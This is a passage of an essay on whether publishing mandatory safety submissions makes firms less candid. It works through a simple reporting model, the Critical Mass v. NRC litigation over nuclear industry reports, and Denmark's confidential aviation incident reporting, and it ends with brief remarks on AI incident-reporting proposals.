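# Does publishing mandatory safety submissions make firms less candid?

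## The two claims and how to test them

Many laws require companies to tell a public authority what they know about the safety of their products and plants. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) describes how a drug company in the United States must file its clinical trial data with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it may sell a new medicine. An aircraft maker must send test results to the Federal Aviation Administration, and a chemical company must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its studies of toxic substances. Legislators have recently placed similar duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Depending on the law, the documents stay with the authority or are published, either whole or with passages redacted, such as those containing confidential business information (commercial information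 that a regulator may or must withhold).

A mandatory submission is safety information that a firm must by law give to a public authority. American courts have treated the distinction between this and information a firm volunteers as important. Candor is how completely, specifically and accurately a submission states what the firm knows, above all what is unfavourable. A submission can be accurate without being complete, for example when every sentence is true but the worst result is left out.

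The chilling claim, which firms often make, is that publication would lead them to submit less evidence, or to write it up more vaguely or defensively. The discipline claim is that publication improves submissions, because outsiders can find errors and omissions. Both could be true of the same law. Publication might lead firms to leave out some findings and report the rest more carefully, and the net effect would then depend on which findings the regulator most needed.

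### Four ways of holding back

Suppose a maker of truck brakes must send its regulator a safety file each year, and anyone can read it. In a cold-chamber test, the firm finds that 3 of 200 units lose pressure below minus 20 degrees. It might leave the test out, so the file contains fewer items, or it might include the test but write that "performance varied under extreme conditions". If such wording gets vague enough, it becomes boilerplate, which is standard language that would fit many firms and tells the reader little about this one.

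Lawyers might also rewrite the page, keeping the figure of 3 in 200 but adding qualifications and a denial that it indicates a defect, because they are writing for a future jury as well as the agency's engineers. This defensive drafting is the hardest form to judge, since a lawyer's caution can remove a careless error as easily as a useful admission. Upstream chill would occur if the company decided, the following winter, not to run the cold-chamber test, or told its engineers to discuss the results by telephone and write nothing down.

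Anyone who reads a submission can see vague wording. They can detect a missing test only if another record of it exists, and a test that nobody ran leaves no record. Theory still gives good reason to expect upstream chill, meaning that firms investigate less when they must disclose what they find. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that choose how much to learn about their products' risks. For a given level of knowledge, consumers are better off when disclosure is mandatory. But firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves, and this effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society. The model concerns disclosure to consumers, so it is directly relevant to publication. A duty to tell only a regulator could have a similar effect if the regulator would act on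 bad news.

### What a legal duty gets, and what it misses

Regulators depend on firms for information because firms know more. When the FDA set out to regulate tobacco, its laboratories spent weeks testing cigarettes for signs of added nicotine and found nothing useful. The better evidence came from inside the industry. Coglianese and colleagues model the regulator's problem as a game in which firms gain if they all keep quiet. In the simplest version, two firms each receive 10 if both keep quiet and 6 if both talk. If only one talks, it receives 8 and its rival receives nothing. Neither firm gains by breaking the silence alone, so both keep quiet. But if one firm would receive 11 for talking alone, because the resulting rule would burden its competitor more, it talks, and the rival, expecting this, talks too. A regulator therefore looks for a firm whose interests differ from the rest, or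 tries to create one with rewards and penalties.

Compulsion is one such penalty, and it reaches firms that would never volunteer bad news. Coglianese and colleagues find it weak for three reasons. First, information demands are politically unpopular. Second, the regulator must already know enough to ask the right question, and firms rarely answer more than they are asked. Third, although a missing submission is easy to notice, it is very hard to prove that a firm left something out of one it sent.

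The EPA learned how large that last gap could be when it offered a five-year amnesty to companies that had failed to hand over studies of toxic substances. They turned in 11,000 old studies, which they had not submitted earlier even though the law allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. Some of the companies blamed unclear rules rather than any wish to hide the studies, and it is impossible to tell from the count how much fear of publicity contributed. But the episode does establish that an agency can fail to notice when companies leave out required documents on a large scale.

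Coglianese and colleagues also argue that regulators need some privacy, because a firm or employee who breaks an industry's silence risks retaliation, and openness lets the industry identify them. They promised their own interviewees anonymity to encourage candor. This is a serious argument for the chilling side, but it applies best to informal telephone calls, which a firm can decline to take. When every firm must file the same report, filing alone doesn't break the industry's silence. A frank filing still can, if what the brake maker reports about its own valves is equally true of its competitors' valves. The argument therefore partly applies to mandatory submissions, and applies more strongly where firms share a technology.

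### What outside readers could add

The same article also partly supports the opposite claim. When regulators consult several sources, each firm has another reason to be honest, because the others may contradict it. Publication increases the number of possible sources. An accident victim, a former employee or a university laboratory may recognise that a figure is wrong. Rivals and researchers can compare twenty submissions and ask why only one leaves out a cold-weather test. A regulator working alone may not know enough to question a firm's answers. David Kessler, who led the FDA during its tobacco inquiry, recalled of the companies' answers that "we had no way to challenge them".

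Outsiders can also watch the regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that if more had been public earlier about the positions and uninsured deposits of SVB, an American bank, outsiders might have raised alarms about risks that regulators were not recognising. This is conjecture, and much financial data about banks was already public. Still, it identifies a benefit that has little to do with the firm's honesty, because even a perfectly candid submission is of no use if the official who receives it does nothing.

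### A model of one report

One inequality from the economics of law enforcement can express both claims. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) consider a person who has caused harm and can either report it and pay a guaranteed sanction, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. The person reports if and only if the sanction for reporting is no greater than the larger sanction multiplied by the probability of detection.

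Publication gives firms another reason to withhold bad news. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) describes a bank whose supervisor publishes what it learns. If the bank reports bad news, it faces the market's reaction as well as the supervisor's response. A healthy bank has little to fear from either, so banks are reluctant to share information just when the supervisor most needs it.

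Together these give a rule for a firm that holds a bad finding. It reports the finding plainly if

R + P ≤ qF

where R is the regulatory cost of reporting (a recall, extra tests, a delayed approval), P is the added cost of publicity, q is the chance that someone detects concealment and F is the penalty for it. Under secrecy P is zero. Let R be 20 and F be 200, in any unit of money.

| Regime | R + P | q | qF | Does the firm report? |
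|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 20 | 0.15 | 30 | Yes |
| Publication, outsiders detect much more | 50 | 0.30 | 60 | Yes |
| Publication, outsiders detect slightly more | 50 | 0.20 | 40 | No |

Under secrecy, the firm favors reporting by a margin of 10. Publication adds a P of 30, which turns that margin into a shortfall of 20. With a penalty of 200, the probability of detection, q, must rise by at least 0.10, to 0.25, for the firm to keep reporting. The chilling claim is that P is large compared with that rise in q, and the discipline claim is the reverse.

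How much q rises depends on what readers can check a submission against. Truck fleets in cold regions will know something about brakes that fail in winter. But outsiders may be unable to reproduce a company's internal simulation, in which case publishing the file does little to reveal that the simulation was left out. The rise also depends on q's starting level. Large banks are under continuous on-site examination, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks*. That leaves outside readers less concealment to catch than they might find in an industry that sends its regulator one document a year.

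The regulator has some control over the other terms. In the bottom row of the table, it could restore reporting by cutting R from 20 to 10 or raising F from 200 to 250. In Kaplow and Shavell's optimal scheme, the sanction for reporting exactly equals the expected penalty for silence, so any publicity cost would stop the reports unless the regulator also changed something else.

### What the inequality leaves out

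The rule starts with a firm that already has a bad finding, so it misses upstream chill, where firms avoid tests that might produce one. In the middle row, the firm reports under publication, and a bad finding costs it 50 instead of 20. If a test has a one-in-ten chance of producing such a finding, publication adds 3 to the expected cost of running it, and a firm that barely found the test worth doing will drop it. The regulator still receives every finding, but firms produce fewer of them. A law can counter this by requiring specific tests, but only ones its drafters thought of.

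The table leaves out another effect, which favours publication. The public usually hears about concealment when it is discovered, and a cover-up may damage a firm more than the original finding would have. Suppose this damage costs the firm an additional 50. The expected cost of silence in the bottom row then becomes 0.20 × 250 = 50, which is just enough to make the firm report. The firm can suffer the same loss under secrecy if the regulator prosecutes it in open court.

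Reporting is also a matter of degree. Coglianese and colleagues acknowledge that they treat disclosure as a choice between the full truth and nothing, and leave out selective release, framing and spin. *Self-Reporting of Pollution*, an older model of firms that monitor their own emissions, is more realistic because it gives under-reporting its own penalty and probability of detection. Neither model covers the brake maker's phrase about extreme conditions, which reduces P and exposes the firm to little risk of F, since few courts would punish it as concealment. If publication mainly pushes firms towards such language, a count of reports will show no change.

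R does not stay constant either. Prescott and Slivinski mention the argument that disclosure is useful because it may force a supervisor to act early. Earlier action benefits the public but makes reporting worse for the firm.

Finally, P may be above zero even if the government keeps its files closed. If firms may publish their own results, those with the best results will do so to avoid being taken for average. The next best will then publish for the same reason, and so on until only the weakest are silent and everyone can infer that their results are poor. Economists call this unravelling. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, concludes that letting banks release their examination reports is effectively the same as making supervisors release them, and he defends the American rules that forbid banks to release them.

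### The missing baseline

These claims are hard to test because outsiders usually cannot read submissions made under secrecy. When a law opens the files from a certain date, researchers can study what firms write afterwards but have nothing earlier to compare it with. If the new documents are full of boilerplate, publication may have caused it, or the old ones may have been just as empty. Officials have seen both, but their accounts are unreliable because the comparison also reflects on how well they used the earlier ones. The officials' own work is hard to assess too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) complains that outsiders can hardly tell whether bank examinations are timely and robust.

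Researchers can partly get round this. Amnesties, lawsuits and leaks sometimes make old documents public. Independent records of the same events, such as hospital data or police reports, can show what a submission left out. Some agencies publish counts of reports but keep the text confidential. Coglianese and colleagues suggest keeping parts of the regulatory process confidential for three to five years and then releasing the records, as a compromise between frankness and accountability. This would also give researchers documents written under temporary protection, though the writers would have known that the protection would end.

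Given these limits, what a case can prove depends on what firms had to submit, who could read it, what exactly changed and when, how the outcome was measured, and whether anything else changed along with publication. A form with fixed boxes leaves less room for vagueness than an open narrative, and a file open to rivals and plaintiffs exposes a firm more than one open only to accredited researchers. The volume, specificity and accuracy of reports need to be measured separately. Volume is the easiest to count but also the easiest to misread, because a fall in reports may mean that firms are hiding accidents or that they are having fewer of them. Legislators who open files often do so after a disaster, and they tend to raise penalties, redesign forms and hire inspectors in the same statute. In the model, P, q and F then all change at once, and we cannot tell from a change in firms' reports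 alone which of them was responsible.

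## Nuclear safety reports and the courts' test of candor

In 1984 a consumer organization called Critical Mass Energy Project asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, for safety reports that the industry had written about itself. The NRC refused. Judges ruled on the refusal five times over the next eight years, and much of the argument was about whether plant staff would speak less frankly if the public could read the reports. Nobody had yet published the reports, so they could not be compared with reports written by people who expected publication.

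The industry gave the reports to the NRC by agreement, not because it was required to. But the NRC could have demanded them, so the judges had to consider what a legal duty to submit them would have changed.

### What the industry's reports added

Electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island, so that plants could review one another's safety. It had about 400 engineers and other staff at the time of *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)* (Edwards and Randolph, 1991). INPO collected accounts of faults and incidents from its members and sent back three types of report. Significant Event Reports described an incident and discussed its possible causes. Significant Operating Event Reports went into more detail and made recommendations for plants in general. Operation and Maintenance Reminders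 dealt with smaller problems and how plants had fixed them. From 1982, INPO also sent copies to the NRC, on the understanding that the NRC would not pass them on without INPO's consent.

The NRC already received public reports on the same events. A plant's operator had to file a licensee event report within 30 days of discovering a reportable safety event, and these reports contained essentially the same objective data as INPO's.

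INPO added analysis and opinion. Its staff interviewed people who knew about the incident and, according to Jackson (1990) in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, tried to draw them into "rumination" critical of themselves or their colleagues. INPO and the NRC said the value of the reports lay in what these interviews revealed about root causes, which often involved human error.

If an operator closes the wrong valve, the official report might give the time, the valve and the effect on the reactor. The operator might tell INPO's interviewer that two valves have nearly identical labels, that he has made the same mistake before, and that he thinks the night shift is too tired to catch it. Some of this may be wrong, but an engineer trying to prevent the next mistake would want to hear it.

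Jackson compared the two documents to a hospital's record of a patient's care and a committee's later review of the case. By comparing them for many incidents, a researcher could have seen what the public, compulsory report left out. The comparison would not have isolated the effect of publication, because the public report had a different purpose and often came from different people. INPO and the NRC gave the court sworn statements on how the documents were related, but filed those statements under seal.

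### What the NRC had to prove

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency has obtained from someone else. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington, ruled in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* that information was "confidential" if its release was likely to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future, or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The supplier's wish for secrecy was not enough. The Department of Justice noted that by 1983 this had been the principal standard for nearly a decade. The government was then challenging it in another appeal court.

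Nobody argued that release would hurt INPO competitively, so the NRC had to show impairment. In 1986 the district court accepted that it had, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). A year later a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit disagreed, in an opinion by then-Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

INPO said that it would stop volunteering its reports to the NRC, but it did not say that it would stop writing them or sending them to its members. The NRC conceded that it had "ample statutory authority" to demand the reports, so the remaining danger was that they would become less useful. The district court had made no finding about that, and FOIA puts the burden of justifying a refusal on the agency. The panel therefore sent the case back for evidence to support what it called a "necessarily uncertain prediction" that release would reduce the reports' quality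 enough to justify withholding them. It also let the NRC argue that having to compel the reports would make it a less efficient or effective regulator.

### The evidence on both sides

INPO then joined the case on the NRC's side, and officials from both bodies, all experienced nuclear professionals, filed many sworn statements. They said that plant staff were comfortable speculating in front of others in the industry, who would understand a half-formed theory. They predicted that staff would hold back if their remarks might publicly embarrass a colleague or make the industry look bad.

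Critical Mass filed no evidence of its own and relied on inferences from what the NRC had conceded. It pointed out that the official event reports were public and often revealed human error, yet the NRC accepted that they were truthful as far as they went. This is good evidence against the view that publicity stops plants from admitting mistakes at all. It is much weaker evidence about whether publicity discourages an operator from explaining why he thinks he made the mistake, which the official report did not have to include.

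Critical Mass also argued that a worker who admits an error has more to fear from his employer than from a stranger, and that employers already received INPO's reports. This seems the stronger inference. But INPO's executive vice president, whose organization wanted the reports kept secret, swore late in the case that they had never led an employer or the NRC to discipline a source. If he was right, workers had little reason to fear their employers or the NRC, and their frankness with them doesn't show how frank they would be if the public could read the reports too.

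### Two judgments on one record

Jackson ruled for the NRC in March 1990, but he did not find that candor would fall. He wrote that "neither more declarations nor a parade of witnesses could definitively resolve" that issue in advance. He based his ruling instead on how disclosure would affect the NRC's relationship with INPO. If the reports became public, he reasoned, INPO would stop sharing them and the NRC would have to compel it to hand them over, which INPO had promised to resist. He expected lawsuits and delay, after which the two would at best be "wary allies" who duplicated each other's work.

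He also gave weight to both bodies' sincere belief that candor would suffer. That belief is some evidence of how INPO would respond to publication, because INPO controlled its own response, but it is poor evidence of how a control-room operator would respond.

The D.C. Circuit reversed Jackson in April 1991. Harry Edwards, writing for the panel, found no evidence that the relationship between INPO and the NRC would break down. Both wanted safe plants, he reasoned, and INPO had every reason to show that the industry could regulate itself. He also wrote that the NRC would not need to go to court for each report, because it could issue a regulation requiring plants to forward whatever INPO sent them. Edwards added that if a threat to resist were enough, any supplier could make its information confidential by making such a threat.

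On candor, Edwards accepted that the NRC would be justified in withholding the reports if limited circulation were necessary to their quality, but he found no proof that it was. The record contained no testimony from working-level employees, and it didn't show whether the people INPO interviewed even knew who would receive the reports. The only evidence came from officials of the two bodies resisting disclosure, and he dismissed it as "self-interested speculations". He also noted that the reports did not name their sources, although the INPO executive had said that an informed reader might sometimes work out who was involved.

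Edwards sent the case back again, this time with a list of the evidence that would help. He wanted to know how widely the reports actually circulated, and whether interviewed staff knew circulation was limited, relied on that, and thought it affected their willingness to talk.

The most useful item on the list is whether staff knew that the public could not see INPO's reports, because answering that requires no forecast. If they did not know, confidentiality cannot have made them frank. A short survey could have settled this in 1991. Asking staff what they would do after publication would have produced weaker evidence, because the question was hypothetical and their employers opposed release. INPO could have run a better test by telling a random selection of interviewees that the public might read the report, then comparing how much they said with how much the others said.

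The case never measured lost candor. Both sides only predicted what would happen if the reports were published. Neither Jackson nor Edwards considered whether outside readers might have improved the reports by catching errors. Jackson acknowledged a general public interest in information about nuclear safety, but the argument in court was about how much harm publication would do.

### The 1992 ruling

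Randolph joined Edwards's result only because precedent bound him. He complained in a separate opinion that *National Parks* had added a requirement that was not in the statute, and a second judge on the panel agreed. This encouraged the government to ask the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The full court agreed to do so, and vacated the 1991 ruling before anyone could gather the evidence that Edwards wanted.

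The court decided the case on August 21, 1992, by seven votes to four. James Buckley, who had dissented in 1987, wrote for the majority. He kept the *National Parks* test but confined it to information that suppliers must give the government. Volunteered information would count as confidential if it was of a kind that the supplier "would not customarily release to the public". INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the NRC could withhold them without proving anything about candor. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993 (Department of Justice, *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand*, 1993).

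The majority justified the distinction between volunteered and compelled information by what the government risks losing through disclosure. If an agency publishes volunteered information, the supplier may "refuse further cooperation", and the agency may stop receiving it. If the agency compels a firm to supply information, it will keep receiving it, but the information may become less reliable. The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) explains that the NRC's unused power to compel the reports made no difference. The court said it would not interfere with an agency's judgment about how best to get the information it needs.

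The majority was right that a legal duty can make a firm submit a document without ensuring that the document is candid. The judges treated reliability as a separate concern, which accepted that publication could make firms less candid even in mandatory submissions.

The distinction fits INPO's reports badly, though. Their frankness depended on what an operator told an interviewer. The NRC could order plants to hand over every page, but it had no practical way to make the operator mention a tired night shift. In the reporting model, the chance that anyone detects an opinion he kept to himself is close to zero, so even a small fear of publicity could keep him quiet. That fear would be the same whether INPO sent the report to the NRC voluntarily or under a regulation. Yet the 1992 rule protected the report automatically if INPO had volunteered it, but required the NRC to prove harm if the agency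 had demanded it.

The record better supports the argument about availability, but that argument matters less to safety. INPO had said plainly that it would stop volunteering its reports, and there was no reason to doubt it. The NRC could then have required plants to send them. Issuing a regulation might have taken time and lost the agency goodwill, both of which matter, but the agency would still have had the reports.

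### The objection to letting suppliers decide

Ginsburg dissented, joined by Edwards and two other judges. The judges who had written both appeal rulings asking for evidence were now in the minority. Edwards had already made the main objection to the majority's approach in 1991. He argued that if confidentiality depends on the supplier's preference, a company can decide whether the public sees information the government holds, even when the government could have obtained it by regulation. An objective test requires someone to show that release would do harm.

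Randolph, also writing in 1991, answered by asking what is wrong with letting suppliers decide. He argued that businesses, like people, prefer to keep some things to themselves, and that a secret is no less confidential because its release would cause only discomfort. He thought any further requirement was a matter for Congress. His argument about the meaning of "confidential" is hard to rebut, but it doesn't support the claim that secrecy makes safety reports more candid, and he did not need that claim to reach his result.

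The rule also gave agencies that wanted to keep reports from the public a reason to request them rather than require them, because reports submitted voluntarily were easier to protect. Jackson had noticed a similar oddity in 1990. He wrote that if the NRC's own investigators had interviewed the same workers in the same way, a different exemption would probably have protected their reports from release.

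### Which submissions count as compelled

Buckley's opinion did not define "voluntary" or "required", and the Department of Justice tried to settle the question for agencies in its 1993 guidance. Under that guidance, information that a company must supply to bid for a government contract or apply for a license is compelled, even though the company chooses whether to bid or apply. An informal condition of doing business with the government can also make a submission compelled, as in *National Parks*, where companies had to give information to the National Park Service in order to operate in the parks.

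A submission counts as compelled, however, only if the agency has actually used its power to require it. In one earlier case of voluntary submission listed in Ginsburg's dissent, a manufacturer had sent the Food and Drug Administration research data on a product at the agency's request, before any regulation required it. The same data would have been compelled once such a regulation was in force. The Department of Justice expected that most commercial information reaching agencies would count as compelled and so remain subject to *National Parks*. The 1992 ruling therefore still required evidence for mandatory submissions.

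In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the requirement of showing substantial competitive harm. Commercial information that a firm customarily and actually keeps private can now be confidential even if the law compelled the firm to supply it, at least where the government has assured the firm of privacy. Mandatory submissions now get close to the protection that INPO's voluntary reports received in 1992.

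In 2016 Congress added a separate condition that an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. How much this matters for candor depends on which interests Exemption 4 protects. If it protects only the firm's commercial interests, a prediction that publication would make reports vaguer is irrelevant. But the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide 2004 Edition* (2004) also counted the reliability of submitted information among the exemption's purposes. An agency that relied on that purpose would have to explain why publication would make compelled reports less reliable, and could sensibly start with the kinds of evidence that Edwards listed in 1991.

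## Aviation incident reports after Denmark made them confidential

In 2001 Denmark's parliament made aviation incident reports confidential, and counts from before and after the change show that air traffic controllers began to report far more. The judges who ruled on the nuclear industry's reports had only predictions about how publicity affects candor. The Danish law also protected people from punishment if they reported incidents and penalised them if they did not, so confidentiality explains at most part of the rise.

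### What the law changed

Peter Majgård Nørbjerg was head of incident investigation at Naviair, which employs all of Denmark's air traffic controllers. He described the reform in a volume compiled by Hayhurst and Holloway (2003), *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents*. Before 2001, controllers had to report losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, but many went unreported. A controller who admitted a mistake risked a fine or a suspended license, and the Danish press was aggressively covering safety lapses at some airlines. Sweden had about as much civil traffic but received considerably more reports.

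In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association said on national television that her members did not report incidents because they feared punishment and disclosure. Members of parliament asked the association to explain, and parliament passed the confidentiality law unanimously in May 2001.

Before Denmark made occurrence reports confidential, pilots filed them under a system that Denmark later described as non-mandatory. The press could obtain the reports on request, and nothing protected the pilots from prosecution, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency.

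From August 15, 2001, pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports had to report incidents. Controllers now also had to report runway incursions (an aircraft or vehicle on a runway without permission), departures from clearances and procedures, and failures of communication, surveillance or data systems. Accidents and the more serious incidents still went to a separate investigation board.

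Officials who receive the reports commit an offence if they disclose them to outsiders. According to the notes to the government's bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2000), this duty of secrecy overrides the public's right of access to documents and prevents the authority from choosing to release a report. The public gets anonymised statistics. The parliamentary committee's report, reproduced by the Faroese parliament, Løgtingið, records that a committee member from the Socialist People's Party wanted these statistics at least every six months, even if they were inconvenient for the industry or the authority.

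A person who reports an event within 72 hours cannot be punished for it, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. This immunity covers only the person who reports. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller can still be punished unless the controller reports it too. Anyone who fails to report risks a fine.

### What the numbers count

Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Nørbjerg warned against comparing the two yearly totals, because controllers now had to report many kinds of event they could previously ignore. The Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government group, repeated both totals in *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) without the warning.

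| Reports counted | Before | After | Same duty to report before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All controllers' reports to Naviair | 15 in the last year | 980 in the first year | No |
| Losses of separation reported to Naviair | about 15 a year | 40–50 a year | Yes |
| Pilots' operational reports to the aviation authority | not stated | up by more than 75% | No |

The second row gives the fairest comparison because it covers the events for which controllers had been punished, and a threefold rise is still large. But the numbers are small, and the increase in reports could reflect an increase in dangerous approaches. Nørbjerg thinks the reform uncovered events that had gone unreported for years, which seems more likely given how suddenly the reports arrived. Naviair could have checked this by searching radar recordings from before and after the reform for losses of separation that nobody reported.

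The rise also lasted. Denmark told ICAO that its aviation authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, about a quarter of them on air traffic control. In *Learning from Incidents* (2007), Henning Christensen, a director at the authority, put the average at about 3,700 a year. Some of the rise may be due to convenience, since the government planned to replace about 20 reporting forms with four. Naviair's investigators also briefed every controller on the new system, with management's support.

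### What investigators did with the reports

Danish reports are confidential but not anonymous, so investigators know who sent each one and can ask that person questions. For every loss of separation, Naviair's investigators collect radar and voice recordings, interview the controllers face to face and write a report with recommendations within ten weeks. A vague first report can therefore become a detailed account. This benefit comes from protecting the reporter's identity and doesn't depend on keeping the final account from the public.

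Shortly after the system began, a Scandinavian Airlines jet taking off from Milan hit a small Cessna that had entered the runway without permission. Naviair and the Danish authority searched their new reports for similar events and found 40 runway incursions. A task force then identified ambiguous signs and lighting at Danish airports and procedures that needed changing. The reports were evidently specific enough to be useful, but no published count measures how complete they were.

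The later figures are harder to interpret. In the autumn of 2002 the authority ran a campaign against runway incursions, which it traced mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Christensen reports 23 incursions in Danish private aviation in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006, and sees gradual improvement. The number more than doubled just after the campaign, probably because pilots had learned to recognise and report incursions. The decline after 2003 may reflect real improvement, but pilots may also have reported fewer incursions as attention to the problem faded. Christensen lists bias, and disagreement over what counts as unsafe, among the system's possible weaknesses.

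### Secrecy or immunity?

The Danish reform changed every term of the reporting rule, R + P ≤ qF, in favour of reporting. Immunity reduced R, the harm from regulatory action, and confidentiality reduced P, the harm from publicity, while the fine raised F, the penalty for not reporting. Requiring both pilots and controllers to report also raised q, the chance of detection, because they often witness each other's mistakes. The number of reports filed after 2001 cannot show how much each change affected reporting.

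An earlier episode comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. In 1997 the Danish authority had to reveal the contents of occurrence reports under the access-to-information law. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen. Reporters had no immunity in either year, so a lack of immunity cannot explain the fall. This is the best Danish evidence that publicity discourages reporting, and it is stronger than the famous figure of 980 reports.

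The Danish evidence has limits. Christensen gives the proportion without the totals, and his authority favoured confidentiality. Much of the reporting was voluntary at the time, so many people could stop without breaking the law. Pilots may also have feared publicity mainly because a newspaper story could lead to a prosecution, in which case immunity alone might have restored some of the lost reports.

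Events in the Netherlands suggest that punishment itself has a large effect on reporting. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam abandoned its take-off when the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon reported in *Flight International* that controllers' incident reports then fell by 50%. He also described a European workshop that cited Denmark's combination of immunity and confidentiality as a success. The Dutch case doesn't completely isolate punishment either, since a criminal trial also brings publicity.

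New Zealand's mandatory system removes identifying details if a reporter asks, but few ask, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. People who report apparently don't worry much about being identified, though those who worry most may not report at all. New Zealand's aviation authority believed that many people hesitated to report because the law could still punish ordinary carelessness.

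According to the Folketinget bill, the Danish authority believed reporting would rise enough only with both protections. It also thought penalizing people for not reporting would be insufficient, because nobody would usually discover these events unless the person involved reported them. Both judgments are plausible, but the authority made them before the reform, and Denmark never tried one protection without the other.

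In *Drawing the Line*, Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, gives three reasons why people in aviation stay silent: they fear looking unprofessional, they expect that their superiors won't want to hear the message, or they fear prosecution. Confidentiality helps with embarrassment and immunity helps with prosecution, but neither does much about superiors who don't want to hear bad news.

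### From controllers to companies

Denmark required companies as well as their staff to report, but the evidence is mostly about individuals. A controller worries about losing a license, a job or the respect of colleagues. Controllers kept reporting even though the system did not fully protect them from these risks. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, investigators may give a reporter's name to management if the event raises doubts about the reporter's competence. The employer can then order retraining or remove the controller from duty, though not as a punishment.

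A company has more to fear than a controller does from customers, investors and people seeking damages. The Danish immunity would do little to protect it from them, because it covers only punishment under aviation law. Secrecy would therefore matter more to a company, which strengthens the claim that publication makes firms less candid.

Companies' reports are also easier to check than individuals' reports. According to the Folketinget bill, airlines, airports and workshops normally held the required information already, because their quality systems included internal reporting. An inspector can compare a company's submission with those files, but has no such files for something that only one controller noticed. A legal duty backed by inspections may therefore make a company report candidly even where it would fail with an individual. The Danish figures do not show which of these differences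 matters more.

Removing names also protects companies less well than individuals. If an agency publishes a controller's mistake without the name, date or airport, the public can learn from it and the controller remains hard to identify. But readers who know the industry can often guess the manufacturer from a detailed report about a product fault, even if the agency removes the product's name.

### The European rules

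European law has since adopted much of the Danish approach. A 2003 directive required each member state to set up a mandatory reporting system. Regulation 376/2014, which replaced the directive in November 2015, is built around "just culture", under which front-line staff are not punished for actions that fit their experience and training but remain accountable for gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, the psychologist James Reason wrote that aviation organizations judged only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events to be culpable. If that is typical, a regulator can protect staff from punishment for most errors while still punishing the worst conduct.

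The directive kept reports confidential to encourage reporting. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), it required so much de-identification that the reports became less useful to regulators, because national authorities and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency could not see crucial details in the shared database.

Member states also held data back from that database. According to the Commission, they feared that others would use it to compare safety records for commercial purposes. That is closer to a company's fear of the market than anything in the Danish controllers' story, but the Commission's explanation is not a measurement of how much states would have shared without that fear.

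Under the Regulation, aviation safety regulators and accident investigators can search the whole European database, while other interested parties must request information. According to a ministerial answer to Folketinget, authorities may use reports only to maintain safety, must protect the identities of reporters and of people named in the reports, and may pass on anonymised information to those who need it to improve safety. The Regulation also adds voluntary reporting, mandatory data fields, quality checks and duties to analyse the reports.

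The Commission evaluated whether the Regulation helped to reduce accidents and deaths between 2015 and 2019. Even a clear fall in accidents could not show that confidentiality had made reports more candid, because the Regulation's better forms, wider duties and better analysis could each have caused it.

### Proposals for AI

Some researchers want AI regulators to learn from this experience. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use, and looks for lessons in aviation safety reporting, drug-safety monitoring and the monitoring of financial transactions. For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues consulted 23 experts on how to report security incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. The paper argues that near misses can be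 a valuable source of learning, which is also why Denmark chose to collect reports of events in which nobody was hurt.

Their experts also warned that incident reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. These risks would be a reason to delay or redact publication even if secrecy had no effect on candor. A public description of an unrepaired weakness could help the next attacker, whereas a description of a controller's mistake rarely carries that risk.

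Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to include records such as message histories and execution logs. Investigators could compare these with the reporter's account, as they can with radar and voice recordings in Denmark. But the company would usually control the logs, and the new AI incident-reporting duties fall mainly on companies. The nearest equivalent to a Danish controller is an engineer at one of those companies who notices a failure and must decide whether to tell anyone. Immunity and confidentiality might well persuade the engineer to speak, but the Danish evidence gives much less reason to expect the same of the employer.

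## Drug trials: what companies told regulators and what they told the public

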